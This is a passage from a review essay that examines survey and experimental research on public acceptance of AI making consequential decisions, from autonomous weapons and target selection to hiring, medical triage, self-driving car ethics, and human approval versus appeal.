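The choice of Boko Haram as the target might have inflated support for the drone strike. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, tested whether the type of enemy affects support, using a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment varied the information about the risk of misidentifying targets and described the opponent as either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the identity of the enemy had no significant effect. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

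The effect of risk isn't limited to Americans or to terrorist targets, which is reassuring. But the experiment varied the risk and the enemy instead of the human's role, so it is better evidence of how people respond to accuracy than of where they want humans to intervene.

Support for autonomous weapons can also depend on what they are for, how well they work and whether other countries are developing them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a 2015 US experiment in which 61% supported autonomous weapons that protected US soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, compared with 41% when the weapons were for attack and worked no better. Charli Carpenter criticised this experiment, by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, in Duck of Minerva's *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), and Horowitz defended it in Duck of Minerva's *building social science knowledge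 on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). A later section covers their dispute. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions changed if people believed another country was working on them. People who answer a general question about such weapons probably assume a purpose and an enemy.

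A Japanese study seems to contradict the aversion to autonomous weapons. In *Public perceptions of autonomous lethal weapons systems*, Arai and Matsumoto (2023) asked people to imagine commanding one side in an urban battle. Sending soldiers would result in 210 casualties: 10 of their own combatants, 100 enemy combatants and 100 enemy civilians. Using autonomous weapons would result in 100 casualties, all on the enemy side. Of the 445 people whose answers passed the quality checks, 48.8% would use the weapons, 24.0% would not and 27.2% found it difficult to decide.

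Only about half of respondents chose the autonomous option even though it came with less than half the casualties, so this is poor evidence that people are indifferent to who selects the targets. The scenario did not say how many of the 100 enemy casualties would be civilians, and respondents' expectations about civilian casualties seem to have mattered a great deal. Of those who thought the weapons would reduce civilian casualties, 78% would use them, compared with 41% of those who expected an increase.

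Arai and Matsumoto also asked about remote weapons, again as an alternative to sending soldiers, and 57.1% would use them, compared with 48.8% for autonomous weapons. The Japanese respondents probably did prefer a human operator, though by a much smaller margin than the Americans who had to choose one drone or the other. Arai and Matsumoto call the difference not significant and conclude that people hardly distinguish between the two weapons, but that conclusion looks wrong. The same 445 people answered both questions, and 37 more of them would use remote weapons than autonomous ones. A standard test for paired answers would find this gap not significant only if about four in five people would use just one of the two weapons, which is very unlikely.

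*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* says the Japanese study reveals increasing acceptance. A single survey can't show an increase, and Arai and Matsumoto's comparison with earlier research relies on a Dutch study that used a different scenario. Their experiment randomised only the order of the scenarios and questions. Everyone answered about both kinds of weapon, so some may have adjusted their second answer to match their first.

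The Japanese respondents who refused to use autonomous weapons gave different reasons from the Americans. Nearly half of the Japanese group chose the answer that machines killing and injuring people is against human dignity. About 30% chose the answer that machines cannot be held responsible for accidental shootings, and only 12% chose technical failure. The method is a simpler explanation for the difference than culture, though culture might explain some of it. Arai and Matsumoto offered a list of reasons that included dignity, whereas the Americans gave reasons in their own words. People may choose dignity from a list even if they would not have thought of it themselves.

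### AI that finds targets for a human to approve

Armies can use software to search images and sensor data and propose targets, while officers decide which ones to strike. This is a middle option between having humans find every target and having a machine find and attack targets alone. According to press reports, the United States used AI-enabled target selection in its 2026 air strikes on Iran. If people mainly want a human to have the last word, they should accept software that only proposes targets much more readily than a fully autonomous weapon.

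In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues from early 2026, respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three of the uses were non-lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The table shows the average ratings for the three lethal uses and how strongly people agreed, also from 1 to 7, that machines must not make life-and-death decisions unless a human is in control.

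| Country | AI identifies possible targets for future air strikes | AI suggests attack options during combat | AI defence system detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
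| United States | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

People were fairly comfortable with AI that identifies targets. In every country, its average rating was within 0.15 points of the rating for drones that disrupt communications, which need not hurt anyone. The system that also destroys what it detects was rated lower, by 0.3 points in Taiwan to 0.8 in the United Kingdom. This is consistent with people minding much less when a machine selects targets than when it attacks them.

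But these uses also differ in the task, so the human's role may not explain the whole gap. Jungherr and colleagues described the autonomous system as defensive, which probably made it more acceptable than a drone hunting for people in a village would have been. They suggest that an offensive version would be more strongly linked to principled opposition.

Jungherr and colleagues describe average support for all six uses as above the scale's midpoint, which they give as 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. The mistake makes little difference, because every average is above 4 except the British rating of the autonomous system. A more serious problem is that many people answered "cannot assess" for all six uses, from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. These people tended to be more strongly opposed to lethal autonomy, so the averages probably overstate support somewhat.

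The last two columns of the table are hard to reconcile. Americans gave an average of 6.05 to the statement that machines should never decide life and death without human control, but they also rated a system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention" at 4.31, which is slightly favourable. Some respondents may have pictured the system shooting at missiles or empty vehicles. Others may have felt that defending soldiers under attack was an exception. It's also easy to agree with a principle when the question omits the drawbacks of following it. Similarly, most Americans in the drone experiment preferred a human pilot until they learned that the pilot was more likely to kill civilians.

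Principled opposition to autonomous weapons was only weakly linked to people's views of most of the uses studied. Jungherr and colleagues measured this opposition with the statement about life and death and two others, which called autonomous weapons unethical and their use morally unacceptable. People who agreed more strongly were slightly more favourable to the non-lethal uses (a standardised coefficient of 0.04) and slightly less favourable to the lethal ones as a group (−0.08). The link was clearer for the autonomous lethal system (−0.17), but even there, people's belief that AI benefits society in general was a much better predictor (0.74). So people who object to machines making life-and-death decisions mostly don't seem to regard finding a target as such a decision.

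They may be underestimating how much finding a target can determine the final decision. Suppose software proposes 80 targets in a morning and an officer has two minutes to review each. She formally makes the decision, but she probably won't discover that a building on the list became a school last year.

### Shortlisting applicants and sorting scans

None of these experiments asked about job applicants or patients, and the results may not carry over. Haim and Yogev's study of government algorithms found that the policy domain affected acceptability more than any safeguard did. Choosing targets also differs from choosing people for a job. A human who makes the final decision can protect people the AI wrongly selects as targets, but not applicants it has already screened out, because she never sees their cases.

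Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for a job. Software shortlists 20, and a manager interviews them and makes an offer. The employer can truthfully say that a human makes the hiring decision, but the software alone rejects the other 480 applicants. If 25 of the 500 would be excellent and the software shortlists 15 of them, the manager can turn down the five weaker candidates on the list, but she can't hire the ten excellent ones the software left out, because she never sees their applications.

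When software proposes military targets for an officer to approve, the people most at risk from a mistake are on the list, so the officer has a chance to save them. When software shortlists job applicants for a manager, the people most at risk are the ones it leaves out, and the manager reviewing the shortlist doesn't see them. Someone could therefore consistently accept the first use and reject the second.

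Hospitals can use software to sort medical scans in two ways. The software can move urgent-looking scans to the top of the pile, in which case a radiologist still reads every scan and a cancer the software overlooks is read later. Or it can clear normal-looking scans, so that the radiologist reads only the rest. Suppose eight of 1,000 scans show cancer, and the software clears 600 scans, including one of the eight. The radiologist can correct any false alarm among the remaining 400, but nobody will find the cancer among the 600 until the patient has symptoms or another scan. A survey question about "AI that sorts scans, with a doctor making the final diagnosis" could describe either arrangement, and patients would have good reason to answer differently about each.

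Research on medical advice suggests an objection that a later human decision might not remove. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka note that consumers prefer human doctors to algorithms for diagnosis because they believe algorithms cannot account for their "unique characteristics and circumstances". An applicant who spent six years caring for her father might worry that software will count the gap in her employment against her. A manager who read her application could take the reason into account, but if the software has already excluded her, the manager will choose only among the other applicants.

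However, the human alternative might look worse in hiring than it did in the drone experiment, where it was a pilot dealing with a single camp. The alternative to shortlisting software may be a tired recruiter who spends thirty seconds on each of 500 applications, or a rule that excludes everyone without a degree. An applicant who knew this might prefer the software. If people care as much about overlooked applicants as they did about safety in the drone experiment, telling them that the software overlooks fewer good applicants could change many minds.

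An experiment could separate these possibilities. Every participant would read that a manager interviews 20 people and makes the offer, and that the shortlist misses ten of the 25 best applicants. One group would read that a recruiter drew up the shortlist, and another that software did. If both groups found the process equally acceptable, that would be good evidence that people don't mind a machine selecting applicants when a human makes the final decision. A third group could read that software drew up the shortlist but any rejected applicant could ask the recruiter to read her application before the interviews, with the same number of excellent applicants still missed. If acceptance rose only in that version, people would want a human who could reach the applicants the software had left out. Researchers would also need to ask participants to imagine themselves as the applicant, because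 an employer with 500 applications may care much more about the 20 people on the shortlist than about the other 480.

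## Who weighs harms against benefits

Two officers can agree on every fact about a target and still disagree about whether destroying it is worth the likely civilian deaths, and more data wouldn't settle their disagreement. Once someone has decided that the harm is acceptable, an operator or the software can launch the missile without further judgment.

Weighing harms against benefits seems to be the stage people would most want to keep for humans. Better performance can justify giving a machine the job of finding targets, but it's unclear what better performance at weighing lives would mean. People may also feel that only someone who understands what a death is should decide whether to risk one. There is good evidence that people dislike machines making life-and-death decisions, but much weaker evidence that they dislike the weighing in particular.

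### Judging each case or setting the rule

Humans can weigh harms and benefits case by case, or they can set a rule in advance and let a machine apply it. Suppose an army programs its drones to call off any strike with more than two expected civilian deaths, where the expected number is the number of people at risk multiplied by the chance that they are there. One house certainly has two people in it. Another has a 10% chance of holding a wedding party of 20:

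0.10 × 20 = 2 expected deaths.

The drone would fire at both houses. An officer judging each case might fire at only the first, because she won't accept even a small chance of killing 20 people. The army could add a rule about weddings, but only if it thought of them beforehand. The drone also has to estimate the 10% itself. If the true figure is 50%, the expected number of deaths is ten, and the rule has failed to do what its makers wanted.

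In a car crash, a driver with half a second has no time to judge the case and brakes or swerves by reflex. A self-driving car follows either a rule that humans set earlier or whatever behaviour its software learned in training. *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2018) points out that the program has to account for such crashes, explicitly or implicitly, before the car is on the road. If it does so only implicitly, perhaps no human has weighed a passenger's life against a pedestrian's.

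### Bigman and Gray's experiments

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, ran nine studies with online participants from the United States and Canada. In most of them, one group read about a machine making a grave decision and another read about a human making it. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, whether it was appropriate for the machine or human to make such decisions, whether the machine or human should make them, and whether that should be forbidden. Bigman and Gray reversed the last rating and combined the three into a permissibility score.

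| Decision | What participants knew about the result | Machine | Human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life and death while driving | Nothing | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.53 |
| Parole for a prisoner | Nothing | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.62 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.90 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 | 0.72 |
| Drone strike on a terrorist | It kills four children instead | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.28 |
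| Drone strike on a terrorist | Good ending for half of participants, bad for half | 1.90 | 3.53 | 1.63 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The decider's past success rate | 2.49 | 2.94 | 0.45 |

In the driving story, participants read only that driving sometimes involves life-and-death decisions, and that in a new car model either a human driver or a computer program would make them. The program's 2.80 is just under the midpoint of 3, so participants were closer to divided than to firmly opposed. The human driver's 4.33 may partly reflect how normal human driving is. The two versions also differed in who did all the driving, not just in who weighed lives.

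In the drone story, a US drone over Baghdad spots a man hiding in a crowded suburb who matches the description of a known terrorist. Either a colonel or a computer system called CompNet decides to fire despite the risk to bystanders. In the study with two endings, the strike either misses him and kills four children on their way to school, or kills him and slightly injures a few civilians. Ratings averaged 3.08 with the good ending and 2.37 with the bad one, a difference of 0.71. The difference between the colonel and CompNet was more than twice as large, at 1.63 points.

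Bigman and Gray found no significant interaction between decider and outcome (p = 0.112), so they couldn't show that people's preference for the colonel over CompNet depended on how the strike ended. The size of that preference may still have differed between outcomes, but it was clear even when the strike went well.

Bigman and Gray conclude that the aversion doesn't come from assuming that machines will make worse decisions. Their evidence only partly supports this, because participants rated whether CompNet should make such decisions in general, and one successful strike is poor evidence of how it would perform in the next hundred. The surgery study in the last row of the table is a better test. Participants read that the doctor or the computer had a success rate of either 75% or 95%, and that doctors average 75%. The gap between human and machine was smaller than in the other two surgery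 studies, but the higher success rate made no clear difference to the ratings, so it's hard to conclude that the success rates reassured participants.

The same success rates mattered a great deal when participants chose between the doctor and the computer. Only 7% chose the computer when both had a success rate of 75%, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%. Similarly, most people in the drone experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka chose the autonomous drone once they read that it was less likely to hit civilians. People seem to rely much more on a success rate when they can compare it with another.

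None of these stories separates weighing harms against benefits from the rest of the decision. The drone story comes closest because the drone finds the man in both versions, so participants can't be reacting to who found him. But CompNet both judges that the risk to bystanders is acceptable and orders the strike. Someone who only wanted a human to give the order would have rated CompNet just as low as someone who only wanted a human to do the weighing.

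One study, by Bigman and Gray, did let people divide the work between a doctor and a computer. It asked its 100 participants who should decide whether to operate on a child hit by a car. He will probably be paralysed for life without surgery, but the surgery has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Four people chose the computer, 32 chose the doctor, and 64 chose the doctor with advice from the computer. In total, 96 wanted the doctor to decide, and 68 wanted the computer involved.

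Bigman and Gray describe this study as relatively inconclusive and advise caution in interpreting it. They also stress that a third of participants didn't want the computer even as an adviser. To recommend surgery, the computer has to weigh paralysis against a 5% risk of death, so most participants accepted a computer that weighs such risks, as long as a doctor could disagree with it. But it's unclear at which stage they wanted the doctor to intervene, because they may have wanted the doctor to weigh the risks again or just to have a veto.

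### Whether machines seem to lack a mind

Bigman and Gray's explanation is that people think a moral decision requires a full mind and that machines don't have one. They divide mind into agency, the capacity to think and plan, and experience, the capacity to feel things like pain and fear. In the drone study with two endings, participants rated CompNet 2.50 out of 5 for agency and 1.10 for experience, and rated the colonel 3.99 and 3.30.

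To test the explanation, Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the gap in permissibility is left after accounting for the ratings of mind. In the drone study with only the bad ending, the gap of 1.28 points breaks down roughly as follows:

1.28 = 0.86 (less experience) + 0.20 (less agency) + 0.22 (everything else).

The remaining 0.22 could easily be due to chance. The perceived lack of mind therefore seems to explain nearly the whole aversion, but the analysis can't easily separate a lack of feelings from other differences between a computer and a colonel, such as the fact that only the colonel can be court-martialed. Almost everyone gave CompNet the lowest possible score for experience, so a very low score almost always means that the participant read about the computer.

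The relative importance of agency (the ability to think) and experience (the ability to feel) also varies between scenarios. A lack of agency mattered more than a lack of experience for parole decisions, and experience made no significant contribution in the study where the child recovers.

Experiments that directly changed how people perceived the decision-maker's mind found smaller effects. Bigman and Gray gave the medical computer an expressive voice and had it describe its own emotions. Its experience score rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but its permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, not a significant change. They suggest people may find an emotional machine unnerving, which would cancel out any benefit. In another experiment, the colonel's permissibility was 0.48 points lower when they described him as having little capacity for feeling and 0.56 points lower when they described him as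 having little capacity for thought.

So people do care whether the person ordering a strike can think and feel. But even the unfeeling colonel scored 2.76, well above CompNet's 1.90 in a very similar story, so a perceived lack of feeling probably explains only part of the aversion. These ratings also predate chatbots that can converse fluently. If the theory is right and people now credit machines with more thought, the aversion should have weakened. Baumann and colleagues found that acceptance fell in Switzerland between 2022 and 2023, which doesn't fit that prediction very well, though their questions were much broader.

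### Objections to the way algorithms decide

People may object to how machines weigh harms against benefits, as well as to what machines are. In *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) argue that people expect an algorithm to choose whichever option should maximise some measurable outcome. Dietvorst and Bartels count a trade-off as morally relevant if it could harm someone or limit their resources, freedoms or rights. Many people believe that some acts are wrong even if they produce better results, so a decision-maker that considers only results will seem to them unfit to make such trade-offs.

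Their participants did expect algorithms to maximise more than humans do, and were less tolerant of algorithms in areas they saw as more morally relevant. This comparison across areas adds to Bigman and Gray's work, which used only grave moral decisions and acknowledges that people might be just as averse to machines making other kinds. The comparison is still not a clean test of weighing, since areas of life that differ in moral relevance tend to differ in other ways too.

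People also objected to human employees trained to maximise. Those employees can think and feel, so a lack of mind can't be the reason. A human presence may therefore not reassure people if the human has to apply a formula. Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst and Bartels work, suggests that organisations consider giving a human the final say when a decision has a clear moral impact. That may well make the decision feel more acceptable, but an employee can have the final say and still be required to confirm whatever saves the most money.

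People seem to respond quite differently to AI when humans have already settled the moral question. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) studied AI that upholds existing moral rules without any discretion, such as a system a clothing company might use to check its suppliers for forced labour. Across five studies, consumers rated AI more positively than humans in this role because they were less likely to suspect it of ulterior motives. Unlike software, a purchasing manager under pressure to cut costs has a personal incentive to overlook a violation.

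This is evidence that people can accept a machine applying a moral rule, but forced labour is an easy case because the company has ruled it out, so no one has to weigh harms against benefits. A drone with a limit of two expected deaths is also applying a human rule, yet it will kill people whom an officer might have spared.

People may specifically want someone who can depart from a rule. In laboratory experiments, students earned money in pairs and could pay a small fee to choose whether a human or a computer would divide it. The computer would apply an agreed rule automatically, while the human could drop the rule after seeing what each student had earned. Three times as many students chose the human as chose the computer. In a second experiment, the human would lose all their pay for changing the rule. Most students then had no preference, and the rest split fairly evenly between human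 and computer. The samples and the sums of money were small, but the students seem to have valued the human's discretion more than simply having a human involved.

### Ethical settings for self-driving cars

Because nobody can judge a crash as it happens, the practical issue for cars is whether the owner, the manufacturer, the government or the public sets the rule. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan about three settings: save the greater number of people, always save pedestrians, or always save the car's occupants. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to buy a driverless car.

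| Setting | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| None specified | 5.13 | 5.66 |
| Every car saves the greater number | 4.14 | 4.17 |
| Every car saves pedestrians | 3.58 | 4.77 |
| Every car saves its occupants | 4.13 | 4.12 |

If all cars had to follow the same rule, 55% of UK respondents wanted them to save the greater number of people, while 55% of Japanese respondents wanted them to save pedestrians. The share of UK respondents who would buy a car that saves its occupants rose from 23% to 57% when they imagined a young relative often riding in it.

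Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that more people would buy driverless cars if owners could choose the setting. They argue that this could save more lives than even the best single rule, because driverless cars should prevent so many crashes. But they never asked how likely people were to buy a car if owners could choose. People also answered the question about a car with no specified setting before they read descriptions of the three settings, so some of the drop in willingness to buy may have come from picturing who would die rather than from losing a choice.

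Their conclusion has some indirect support. About 77% of UK respondents were likely to buy a car under at least one of the three rules, but only 47% were likely to buy one if every car saved its occupants. Letting owners choose the rule could in principle attract everyone in the larger group. But other owners would choose too, and a parent who sets her car to protect her children might be unhappy to learn that her neighbour's car would hit them to protect him.

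In an American study by Bonnefon and colleagues (2016), which Takaguchi and colleagues describe, three-quarters of participants thought driverless cars should minimise the number of victims, but few wanted to buy such a car. If owners set the rule, many might therefore choose one that they wouldn't want everyone else to follow. This is a reason to let a government set it, although that may put off buyers. The UK and Japanese survey can't show whom people would trust to set a common rule, because it included no question about whether the government or the manufacturer would be in charge.

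Asking the public what the rule should be has its own difficulties, because the answers can depend on the options offered. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected nearly 40 million decisions about hypothetical crashes from people in more than 200 countries. Takaguchi and colleagues report that the strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. But participants had to pick which group would live. When Bigman and Gray later added an option to treat the groups equally, about 40% chose it instead of saving the greater number.

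According to Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*, Bigman and Gray argue that letting cars decide whom to save based on personal features contradicts the public's well-documented preference for equal treatment, which Germany's ethics code for automated driving also upholds. A government that wrote the Moral Machine's results into law could therefore adopt a rule that saves the young over the old, even though many of the people it consulted would have preferred no such rule.

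### When people have to make the decision themselves

Most participants in these studies judged how someone else should decide, but Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave participants a real decision to make. A donation could buy either a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven, and the researchers paid it for one participant in ten. Before choosing, half of the participants could hand the decision to an AI, and the other half could hand it to another participant.

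More people delegated the moral decision to the AI than to another human. In the first study, with 800 participants who were mainly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the human. In a larger study with representative samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to the human. This suggests that people don't always prefer another human to a machine, but it isn't evidence that they want machines to make moral decisions, because large majorities kept the decision for themselves.

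The result conflicts less with Bigman and Gray's than it seems to. Bigman and Gray's alternatives to the machine were a doctor, a colonel, a parole board and a driver, whereas Hüholt and Szech offered a stranger with no special knowledge. Their participants also learned nothing about how the AI worked, so their choices may not reflect what they think of any current system.

Hüholt and Szech think that people delegate partly to get rid of responsibility, and that they convince themselves the AI is good enough to take it. In the larger study, delegation to the AI was more common when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (29.7% compared with 25.9%), while delegation to a human was less common (15.9% compared with 20.7%). Participants who could delegate to the AI also rated its abilities slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5 compared with 2.63), which is hard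 to explain if they were reporting a fixed opinion of AI.

If this carries over to professionals who weigh harms for others, they may be more eager than the people they decide for to give that job to a machine. For example, a patient might accept a hospital's software because a doctor makes the hard choices, while the doctor finds those choices distressing and leaves more and more of them to the software.

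### Separating weighing from the rest of the decision

Kramer and colleagues contrast AI that carries out a drone strike specified by humans with AI that controls where the bombs fall, which is the right distinction for this problem. But their surveys asked whether humans or computers should make each of 18 kinds of decision, and didn't divide any decision into parts. They do show that people's opposition to machines varies among decisions that involve weighing harms against benefits. Choosing which patients to include in a round of kidney swaps between donors and recipients is plainly a moral decision, yet the average answer was close to the midpoint between humans and computers.

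Familiarity seems to explain some of the variation. People who knew more about computers making a particular kind of decision tended to prefer computers for it. Kramer and colleagues then had participants read an article about kidney exchanges, and their answers moved about half a point towards computers on a five-point scale. Everyone read some version of the article, so there was no comparison group to show how much answers would have moved just because people were asked twice. If familiarity does have this effect, some of the resistance to machines that weigh harms may arise because the idea is new to people.

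The surgery story could test this directly. In one version, the computer estimates the risks and the doctor decides whether a cure for paralysis is worth them. In the other, they swap roles. A surgeon operates in both versions, and the success rate is the same. If people strongly preferred the first version, that would be good evidence that they care more about who weighs the risks than about who estimates them.

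That preference could still come from wanting a human to have the last word. It would help to test a third version, in which the hospital's doctors and patients agree in advance on the highest risk of death they would accept to cure paralysis, and the computer applies that limit when the child arrives. Humans would have weighed the harm against the benefit, though none would have the last word on the day. If people found this almost as acceptable as having the doctor decide, it would mean they mainly want human values to settle the matter. If they found it no better than letting the computer decide for itself, it would mean they want a human to look at the child's case.

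## Human approval before a decision and appeal after it

Approval and appeal both let a human make the final decision in an individual case, approval before it takes effect and appeal afterwards, but they protect people against different mistakes. Suppose software recommends 1,000 operations, and 20 of them are unnecessary. If a surgeon must approve each one and spots 15 of the mistakes, five patients have unnecessary surgery. If the surgeon only reviews complaints afterwards, all 20 do, and the hospital can do little more than apologize and compensate them. Now suppose a city's software refuses 1,000 parking permits, and 20 of the refusals are wrong. If 12 of those residents appeal and win, they have lost a few weeks of parking near their homes. Approval could have spared them this, but an official would have had to read all 1,000 applications instead of the few dozen that led to appeals.

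This difference depends more on whether someone can reverse the decision than on how serious it is. No one can undo an unnecessary operation, but a second doctor can often reverse a refusal to operate if the illness progresses slowly. A hospital could therefore reasonably require approval when software recommends surgery and rely more on appeals when it recommends waiting.

Appeals also catch only the mistakes that somebody reports. In the example, eight residents who deserved a permit never appealed, and a driver who got a permit he wasn't entitled to has no reason to complain. An official who reviews every case before the decision can catch both wrongly refused and wrongly granted permits. But she has to read each case carefully, and she may stop doing so after 400 correct recommendations in a row.

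### Doctors who approve AI recommendations

A doctor who decides whether to follow a recommendation from software is exercising approval. Many people seem comfortable with this, as most participants in Bigman and Gray's surgery study were. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* describes Mikkelsen and colleagues' interviews with ten patients in northern Denmark, who trusted their general practitioners and would share their health data if AI supported the doctor instead of replacing her. It also describes Tran and colleagues' survey of 1,183 people with chronic illnesses. Half thought AI and body-monitoring devices were beneficial and 11% thought they were dangerous, but patients also worried about technology replacing human care.

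Ten interviews are too few to show how common a view is. These attitudes are also about whether a doctor stays in charge, so we can't infer from them whether patients would accept a doctor who steps in only after the software has acted.

A doctor's approval of an AI's recommendation may be worth less than patients assume. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) note in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* that some deep learning models, which learn patterns from large amounts of data, can outperform health professionals in particular domains, but that nobody can fully explain the models' reasoning. Suppose such a model recommends the right treatment for 92 patients in 100, and the doctor would choose the right one for 85. If she overrules the model whenever she disagrees, 85 patients get the right treatment, the same as without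 the model. If she never overrules it, 92 do, but her approval changes nothing. She improves on the model only if she can tell which of their disagreements are its mistakes, which is hard when she can't find out the reasons for its recommendations.

A doctor may have information about a patient that the model lacks. For example, a patient who lives alone might be unable to manage four injections a day. A doctor who talks to him before approving the prescription can choose another drug, but one who reviews prescriptions only after complaints may not learn of the problem until he needs emergency care.

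Surgery usually requires a second approval, from the patient, who can refuse the operation if able to decide, whoever recommended it. An applicant who is refused a parking permit can only ask the city to reconsider. The patient's consent might therefore make some people more willing to accept AI recommendations about surgery, provided the patient understands them well enough to refuse a bad one.

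### Politicians who approve AI proposals

The clearest evidence that approval can increase acceptance comes from a much less personal decision, the annual budget of the European Union. In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich report an experiment conducted from 8 to 22 April 2019 with 572 members of a German online panel. Participants read about 250 words on how the EU distributes its budget and saw a pie chart of the spending. Everyone saw the same chart, but the last paragraph of the text described one of three procedures: EU politicians decided alone, AI decided alone, or AI proposed a decision and the politicians passed it.

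The table shows how ratings on a five-point scale differed from those for politicians alone.

| What participants rated | AI proposes, politicians approve | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens could take part and be heard | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| The process was fair and appropriate | +0.07 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| The process could achieve the EU's goals | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.22 |
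| They accepted and agreed with the decision | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.35 |

The last row comes close to measuring acceptance directly, since one of its three statements was "I accept the decision". Participants accepted the budget just as readily when politicians approved an AI proposal as when politicians did everything themselves. They accepted it less when AI decided alone, even though the budget was identical.

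Approval had this effect even though participants still considered the process highly automated. They rated the degree of automation at 4.52 out of 5 when AI decided alone, 4.16 when politicians approved its proposal and 2.11 when politicians decided alone. They also rated the politicians' role lower when politicians approved a proposal (3.41) than when they decided alone (4.45). So people can recognise that AI has done most of the work and still accept the result if the right humans must agree to it.

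It may matter a great deal that these humans were elected. A parliament passing a budget has an authority that a junior official signing a refusal letter lacks, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that authority from the effect of approval itself. Approval also didn't restore everything, since participants still thought citizens had less of a say when AI wrote the proposal. The rating for politicians alone was already very low, at 1.90, so participants did not consider the process democratic even without AI.

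The panelists were volunteers, 59% had a university-level education, and they answered more than three years before ChatGPT came out. A sample from the whole population might respond differently today. The budget also has no natural comparison with an appeal, because a reviewer can't reverse it for just one citizen who dislikes it.

### A refused loan

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested human oversight before a decision and appeal after it in the same experiment. Their 267 online participants read about Kim, who applied to a bank for a loan and learned a few hours later that the bank had refused it. The researchers randomly varied four features, which produced 24 versions of the story:

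- whether Kim received an explanation
- whether a human oversaw the decision
- whether and how Kim could appeal
- whether the loan was for a house or a holiday

In the versions with oversight, a bank employee checked the software's decision if the software had low confidence in it. There were two kinds of appeal. In one, Kim could object and send more information, and the same system would reassess the application. In the other, a human who had not been involved before would make a completely new decision from the information Kim had already provided. The remaining participants read that time constraints ruled out any appeal.

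Participants then answered seven questions about the fairness of the process, and the researchers averaged their answers. The option to appeal clearly raised this average. It accounted for 14% of the variation in ratings that the other features did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.14). Human oversight made no detectable difference (p = 0.95). In a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, the results were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. The option to appeal raised ratings as much when an employee had overseen the original decision as when no one had, so participants didn't treat oversight as a substitute for an appeal.

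The questions explain part of this result. One of the seven was about whether a wrong decision could be corrected, and an appeal is by definition a way of correcting one. The option to appeal accounted for 46% of the remaining variation in answers to that question, far more than for the average. But it also made participants more likely to think that Kim could express a view, which follows less directly from what an appeal is.

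The experiment also tested a weaker form of oversight than of appeal. The employee checked only cases in which the software's result was uncertain, so Kim's refusal could have been fully automatic even in the versions with oversight. In the versions with an appeal, Kim could always use it. The experiment therefore suggests that people value a guaranteed review after the decision more than an occasional check before it. It can't show whether they would value an appeal more than an employee who had to approve every refusal.

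Participants' comments suggest that many would have wanted such an employee. When asked what would make the process fairer, 75 of the 267 called for more human involvement, whether or not their version included oversight, and 13 wanted a human to make the final decision every time. However, 47 said that leaving humans out would be faster, and a quick refusal would let Kim try elsewhere. An appeal keeps most of that speed because only people who object have to wait for a human.

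### An official who decides on every case

The same research group later tested an arrangement much closer to approval. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) presented 223 people with a scenario in which a city uses AI to look for illegal holiday rentals. In one version, the AI flagged a suspicious property, and a civil servant evaluated its output and decided whether to send the owner a warning. In the other, the AI's assessment triggered the warning without human involvement.

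This time human involvement made a large difference. Participants rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale when the civil servant decided. They also rated the decision-maker higher on ability, integrity and benevolence (goodwill towards the owner). Ability and integrity predicted how fair people found the process, but benevolence did not once the researchers controlled for the other two, so people seem to have wanted a competent, principled official more than a kind one. Benevolence ratings were negative even with the civil servant, averaging −0.49 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with −1.68 without.

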